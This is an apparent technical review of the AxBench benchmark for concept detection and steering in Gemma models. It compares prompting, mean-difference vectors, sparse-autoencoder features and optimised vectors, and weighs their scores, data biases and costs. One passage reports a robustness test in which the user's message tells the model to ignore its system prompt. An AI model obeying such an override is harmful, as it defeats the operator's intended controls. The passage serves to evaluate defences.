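The detection test uses about 72 new texts per concept. Some are hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative could mention a bank that lends money. Each method scores the tokens of a text, and the researchers combine the token scores into one score per text and calculate the AUROC.

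For steering, the model answers ten general instructions per concept at 14 different strengths, in at most 128 tokens. GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer for concept (c), relevance (i) and fluency (f) on the familiar scale from 0 to 2, and the score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or 0 if any rating is 0. Five of the ten instructions serve only to choose the strength.

In one example, the 9B model had to explain natural selection while expressing positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. When the model was prompted, its answer compared nature to an artist chiselling a sculpture and received ratings of 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5. With an SAE feature, its answer included the line "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and praised the participants' enthusiasm. This answer was fluent but less relevant, and received ratings of 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2.

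### The scores

The table shows averages over the four settings. The "supervised steering vector" is a plain vector trained with the language-modelling loss.

| Method | Source of the direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | output optimisation, several directions | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | input reading and output optimisation | 0.938 | 0.543 |
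| Mean difference | input reading | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | unsupervised learning | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | unsupervised learning, then labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component of differences | input reading | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | input reading | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | output optimisation | 0.912 | 0.026 |
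| Bag of words | – | 0.914 | – |

The mean difference, the probe and ReFT-r1, which learns detection and steering together, were about equally good at detection, with no statistically significant differences between them. But the mean difference scored more than twice as high as the probe at steering, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best directions for the two tasks differ.

In the SAE results, too, better detection did not mean better steering. Choosing the feature that best separated the training texts raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

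Prompting steered best on average, though its lead depended on the model. At layer 10 of the 2B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 and prompting scored 0.70. At layer 31 of the 9B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.40 and prompting scored 1.07.

Wu and colleagues also compared each method on each concept with the labelled SAE feature, counting a tie as half a win. The win rates were 94.5% for prompting, 81.8% for ReFT-r1, 58.7% for the mean difference, 43.0% for the probe and 34.3% for the supervised steering vector.

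The last figure is high for a method with an average score of 0.026 because it consists mostly of ties at zero. At layer 20 of the 2B model, the supervised steering vector averaged 0.001, so it can have scored above zero on only two or three of the 500 concepts, yet its win rate was 32%. This implies that the SAE features also scored zero on about 64% of the concepts. They averaged about 0.42 on the rest. A low average in this benchmark can therefore mean that a method works moderately well for some concepts and scores zero on most.

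### What the detection scores measure

The bag-of-words classifier counts the words in a text and never uses the language model's activations. It still reached an AUROC of 0.914, about the same as the best SAE feature and not far below the mean difference at 0.94. Most AxBench concepts must therefore be recognisable from vocabulary alone, so an AUROC of 0.94 is weak evidence that a direction captures more than a concept's typical words.

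Wu and colleagues attribute the classifier's success to statistical biases in text written by language models. Their dataset has one such bias, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts and Gemma wrote the negative ones. A method can therefore partly separate them by recognising which model wrote each text. This helps less in the test, where GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, but the training set contains no hard negatives.

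This bias also affects the steering vectors. The positive and negative texts answer different instructions, so the mean difference includes differences in topic and writing style as well as the concept. Contrast pairs would have cancelled much of the difference in topic and style. The writing style of the training texts can't influence a labelled SAE feature, because nobody used those texts to choose it. This may partly explain why its detection score is lower than those of the other methods.

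Zou and colleagues designed the principal-component method for closely matched pairs, but AxBench put it at a disadvantage by pairing activations at random. The method's poor scores are therefore weak evidence of how well it works on closely matched pairs.

Concepts are much rarer in ordinary text than in a balanced test set. To test the methods under this condition, Wu and colleagues added 3,600 texts without the concept, so that only about 1% of the texts contained it. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of texts containing the concept that are detected. The ranking of the methods hardly changed. SAE features still performed poorly, even though each is meant to be active on few texts.

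### Why the output-trained vector came last

The supervised steering vector is the only pure example of output optimisation with a single vector in AxBench, and it had the lowest steering score. The setup put the method at a disadvantage, so this score is not strong evidence against the whole family.

Wu and colleagues fixed the length of the learned vectors at 1, except for the supervised steering vector, which they found hard to use with this restriction. They left its length free but still trained it at a single strength. They chose the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data by detection accuracy on ten concepts, even for a method whose training objective is steering.

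The later RePS study used varied strengths, and the same loss averaged 0.65 over the same four settings. Its last place therefore reflects how the researchers trained the vector, not a limit of output optimisation.

The fixed layers may also have lowered the mean difference's score. AxBench used layers for which labelled SAEs existed, while researchers who build mean differences usually search for the best layer. In both models, the mean difference steered much better at the earlier of the two layers. A full search could have found an even better layer, but it would have to more than double the score to match the optimised vectors.

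### Was the test fair to sparse autoencoders?

AxBench's list of concepts helps SAEs in one respect, because every concept comes from a feature in the SAE's dictionary. If someone starts with their own concept, the dictionary may not contain a feature for it.

The drawback is that the features' labels may be wrong. If a label describes a feature badly, the feature fails to respond to the texts GPT-4o-mini writes about that label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels favour concepts tied to particular tokens and often miss more abstract ones, and that this partly explains the low SAE scores. For detection, the rise to 0.917 with a better choice of feature supports this explanation.

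The SAEs for the 2B model came from its base version, while the benchmark steers the instruction-tuned version, but this mismatch probably isn't the main problem. For the 9B model, the researchers used SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version, and these steered about as well as the 2B SAEs and were worse at detection. The comparison is imperfect because the 9B SAEs were also larger, with about 131,000 features instead of 16,000.

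The steering method doesn't explain the low scores either. Wu and colleagues added the feature's direction to the activations, whereas Anthropic usually sets the feature to a fixed value and rebuilds the activation. When Wu and colleagues tried Anthropic's method, the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.088.

*Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) makes the best case that AxBench underestimated SAEs, because its features steered almost as well as LoRA. However, it kept only the best matches between any feature and any Stack Exchange tag. It therefore shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well towards recognisable topics, whereas AxBench tests steering towards a concept given in advance.

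*Steering LLMs?* also found that the judge sometimes mistakenly gave a concept rating of 0 to text that clearly matched the label. In a trial, Danish undergraduates tended to give somewhat higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini. The trial showed no clear sign that the judge favoured particular methods, but it was too small to rule this out.

### Newer models and changes to the test

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and later work has updated only parts of the comparison. The RePS study added two Gemma 3 models but did not test mean differences or SAE features on them.

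While preparing this test, Wu and colleagues found a flaw in AxBench's training data. For the roughly one-third of concepts that are about mathematics or code, the training instructions are mathematics or programming problems, but the test instructions are general requests. This mismatch puts trained methods at a disadvantage compared with prompting, which uses no training data. For the Gemma 3 models, the researchers replaced the mathematics and programming problems with general instructions.

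Scores also rose with the length of the answer. On average, prompting did best with a limit of 768 tokens, six times AxBench's limit. Vectors trained without the marker that ends an answer also scored well, possibly because the judge gives longer answers higher scores. Scores from different versions of the test are therefore not comparable.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) tested a trained "shift adapter" on all 500 AxBench concepts for Gemma-2-2B. It scored 0.87, compared with 0.91 for LoRA. Both scores are much higher than AxBench's 0.64 for LoRA on the same model, but this test used different instructions and answers of only 64 tokens, so only the gap between the two methods is informative. The gap is small but statistically clear, and it suggests that a simple shift of the activations can achieve most of what LoRA does on these concepts.

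### Other concepts, other winners

Wehner and colleagues point out that AxBench's concepts are all of one type, the presence of a narrow, concrete topic in a text. They conclude that the choice between input reading and output optimisation depends on the concept. They also cite Konen and colleagues (2024), who found that an input-reading method was better at steering the sentiment of text.

This difference is plausible. A model has to represent sentiment to understand ordinary text, and positive and negative reviews differ strongly along one direction, which is easy to find by taking the mean difference. AxBench often requires text the model would almost never write, such as biochemistry in an answer about finance. Recorded activations may contain little information about how to produce such an answer, while training on outputs optimises for it directly. But one study of sentiment and one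 benchmark of topics aren't enough to establish a general rule, especially as they also differ in models, training and scoring.

The type of concept also affects how vectors compare with prompts. In the RePS study, Wu and colleagues tried to suppress two kinds of concept in the Gemma 3 models. Prompting worked better for AxBench's topics, but RePS vectors worked better for 20 simple rules, such as answering only in Spanish or using emojis. On these rules, the vectors scored 1.10 on the 12B model and 0.96 on the 27B, while the better of two prompting methods scored 0.82 on both.

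The vectors' lead grew when the user's message told the model to ignore its system prompt. Prompting then scored at most 0.43 and 0.28, while the vectors scored 0.87 and 0.73. A user can tell the model to ignore an instruction but has no access to a vector that the operator adds to the activations. AxBench's main test doesn't measure this advantage, because nobody in it tries to undo the steering.

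### Comparisons by a method's own authors

Most evidence about which method works best comes from people who had just invented one of them. Wehner and colleagues found several papers claiming that a new output-optimisation method beats input reading, but none claiming that a new input-reading method beats output optimisation. They suspect that the researchers who developed new input-reading methods never ran the comparison.

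In the papers that Wehner and colleagues reviewed, representation engineering controlled the concept better than prompting in 18 comparisons and worse in 7. It did better than fine-tuning in 18, equally well in 3 and worse in 5. They warn that most of these comparisons come from papers on representation engineering, which biases the counts in its favour. AxBench, which tested many methods under one protocol, found that prompting clearly did better than representation engineering.

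Failures also tend to go unreported. The survey's counts for different types of concept add up to 107 successful attempts at steering and 14 failures. By contrast, in Braun's more neutral test, steering with mean differences shifted answers in the wrong direction on about a third of questions. Only 35% of the papers in the survey reported how steering affected the model's general abilities, and papers often compared new methods only with early ones that others had already surpassed.

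*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers answers towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of learning goals from remembering to creating, and uses AxBench's scoring. Its method, which optimises sparse features, came first on five of the six levels. For "understand", it scored 0.95, compared with 0.91 for optimisation without sparse features and 0.75 for contrastive activation addition. For "evaluate", it led optimisation without sparse features by only 0.01.

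In such a paper, the comparison between two baselines can be more trustworthy than the headline result, because the authors have less reason to favour either one. Here, the gap between the optimised baseline and contrastive activation addition is also larger than the gap in the headline result. The comparison between baselines can still mislead, since the authors may have spent little effort tuning any of them.

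The same caution applies to AxBench, because the team behind it introduced ReFT-r1 in the same paper and had earlier developed LoReFT. These two methods came first and second among those that edit activations. Wehner and colleagues nevertheless call the comparison unbiased. The team had no similar stake in whether the mean difference beats SAE features, and they reported that prompting beat both of their own methods, which speaks for their honesty. Still, the poor result for the supervised steering vector shows how much unsuitable settings can hurt a baseline, even when nobody intends to favour another method.

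### What one concept costs

Training data is the cheapest part of AxBench. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per text and report a total of about $0.008 per concept for ReFT-r1. That total is roughly the price of 144 texts, so it seems to exclude computing time. Fewer texts may be enough, because ReFT-r1's scores stopped improving beyond a certain training set size.

The amount of computation differs much more, because a mean difference needs only one run per text and no gradients.

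The number of gradient steps used to optimise a vector can be calculated from the published settings. The supervised steering vector was trained for three passes over 72 reference answers in batches of 6, or 36 steps. For the smaller Gemma models, the RePS study made 18 passes over 72 pairs of answers, also in batches of 6, or 216 steps. RePS runs the model on both answers in each pair twice, once while adding the concept and once while removing it, so training one vector takes 72 × 18 × 4 = 5,184 runs. Wu and colleagues report 5 to 8 minutes of training per concept.

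The table is based on texts of 119 tokens, the typical length in AxBench. The SAE figure is for the smallest dictionaries in the first Gemma Scope.

| Method | Texts for one concept | Gradient steps for one concept | Tokens for one concept | Tokens for 16,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 144 | none | 17,000 | 140 million |
| Supervised steering vector | 72 answers | 36 | 26,000 | 410 million |
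| RePS vector | 72 pairs of answers | 216 | 620,000 | 10 billion |
| SAE with 16,000 features | none with labels | one training run for all features | 4 billion | 4 billion |

These figures exclude the search for a good steering strength, which nearly every method needs. In AxBench, testing 14 strengths on five instructions takes 70 steered answers and 210 ratings per concept. If each rating uses 400 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the 210 ratings cost about 2.5 cents at GPT-4o-mini's prices at the time, three times as much as the training texts. For a mean difference, finding the strength therefore takes more work than finding the direction.

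Tuning takes extra compute, but the amount doesn't grow with the number of concepts. The RePS study tried 72 combinations of settings for each method and loss on the smaller models and 168 on the larger ones, about 1,000 training runs in total. Reusing those settings on the same model avoids the search, but a new model may need another one. The mean difference has no training settings, so the only choices are the layer and token position.

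Prompting needs no training, but the instruction takes up context and the model has to process it with every request. Adding a vector takes almost no computation once someone has found it. A vector that takes more work to find can therefore be worthwhile for an operator who will use it millions of times.

### What 16,000 concepts cost

Wu and colleagues also built training data for about 16,000 concepts per model, roughly as many as a small SAE has features. At $0.008 per concept, the texts would cost about $130. Because all concepts share the negative texts, the dataset for the 9B model has about 1.15 million texts instead of 2.3 million. Its answers are also shorter than those in the main benchmark, which reduces the total to about 91 million tokens. Wu and colleagues then trained mean-difference and ReFT-r1 vectors for all these concepts and released them as replacements for SAE dictionaries.

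Training an optimised vector for every concept takes much longer. At 5 to 8 minutes each, 16,000 RePS vectors would take 1,300 to 2,100 hours, or about two to three months on a single graphics processor. The work is easy to divide between processors because each vector is trained separately.

By contrast, most of the cost of an SAE is in one large training run, and each additional concept costs almost nothing. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labels cost $200 per million, which is $0.0002 per feature, or about $3 for a dictionary of 16,000 features. Whether the training run is worth its cost depends on how many concepts someone needs.

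With shared negatives, each additional mean difference takes 72 × 119 = 8,568 tokens, so the 4 billion tokens needed to train the SAE would be enough for roughly 470,000 mean differences. This is nearly 30 times the number of features in the dictionary, so training an SAE of this size takes more tokens than computing a mean difference for each of its features.

The SAE compares better with methods that need more computation. The number of tokens used for the SAE would train about 156,000 supervised steering vectors but only about 6,500 RePS vectors. If a backward pass takes as much computation as a forward pass, these numbers halve to 78,000 and just over 3,200. An SAE could therefore take less computation than RePS for someone who needs several thousand concepts at the same layer. The estimate leaves out the computation for training the dictionary and storing the activations, which would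 raise the break-even point.

It also treats the results as equally good, but on AxBench, labelled SAE features scored 0.165 and RePS vectors about 0.72. Using labelled texts to choose better features removes part of the savings, because the researcher then needs the same texts that would give a mean difference directly. The pipeline in *Steering LLMs?* takes up to 24 hours on one H100 machine for most of the forums. With 50 matches per forum, that is up to half an hour per concept, including steering tests.

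The calculation changes for someone who downloads an existing SAE, because another organisation has already trained it. It doesn't apply to searches for concepts that nobody has named.

Another way to reduce the work of making supervised vectors is to predict them. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on the 16,000 ReFT-r1 vectors they already had, so that it could predict a vector from a description of the concept. Each new concept then takes one run of the predictor and no training texts. For new concepts, the predicted vectors detected almost as well as trained ones, but their steering scores were lower, at 0.42 instead of 0.51 on the 2B model and 0.47 instead of 0.63 on the 9B.

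Vectors trained on one model can also be translated for use in another. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 vectors for the same concepts in both Gemma models and fitted a linear map with an offset between the two sets. On concepts not used to fit the map, the translated vectors kept 86–87% of the steering score of vectors trained directly on the target model, and their detection accuracy was within 0.02. Fitting the map required thousands of vectors in both models, so it saves training only for concepts added later.
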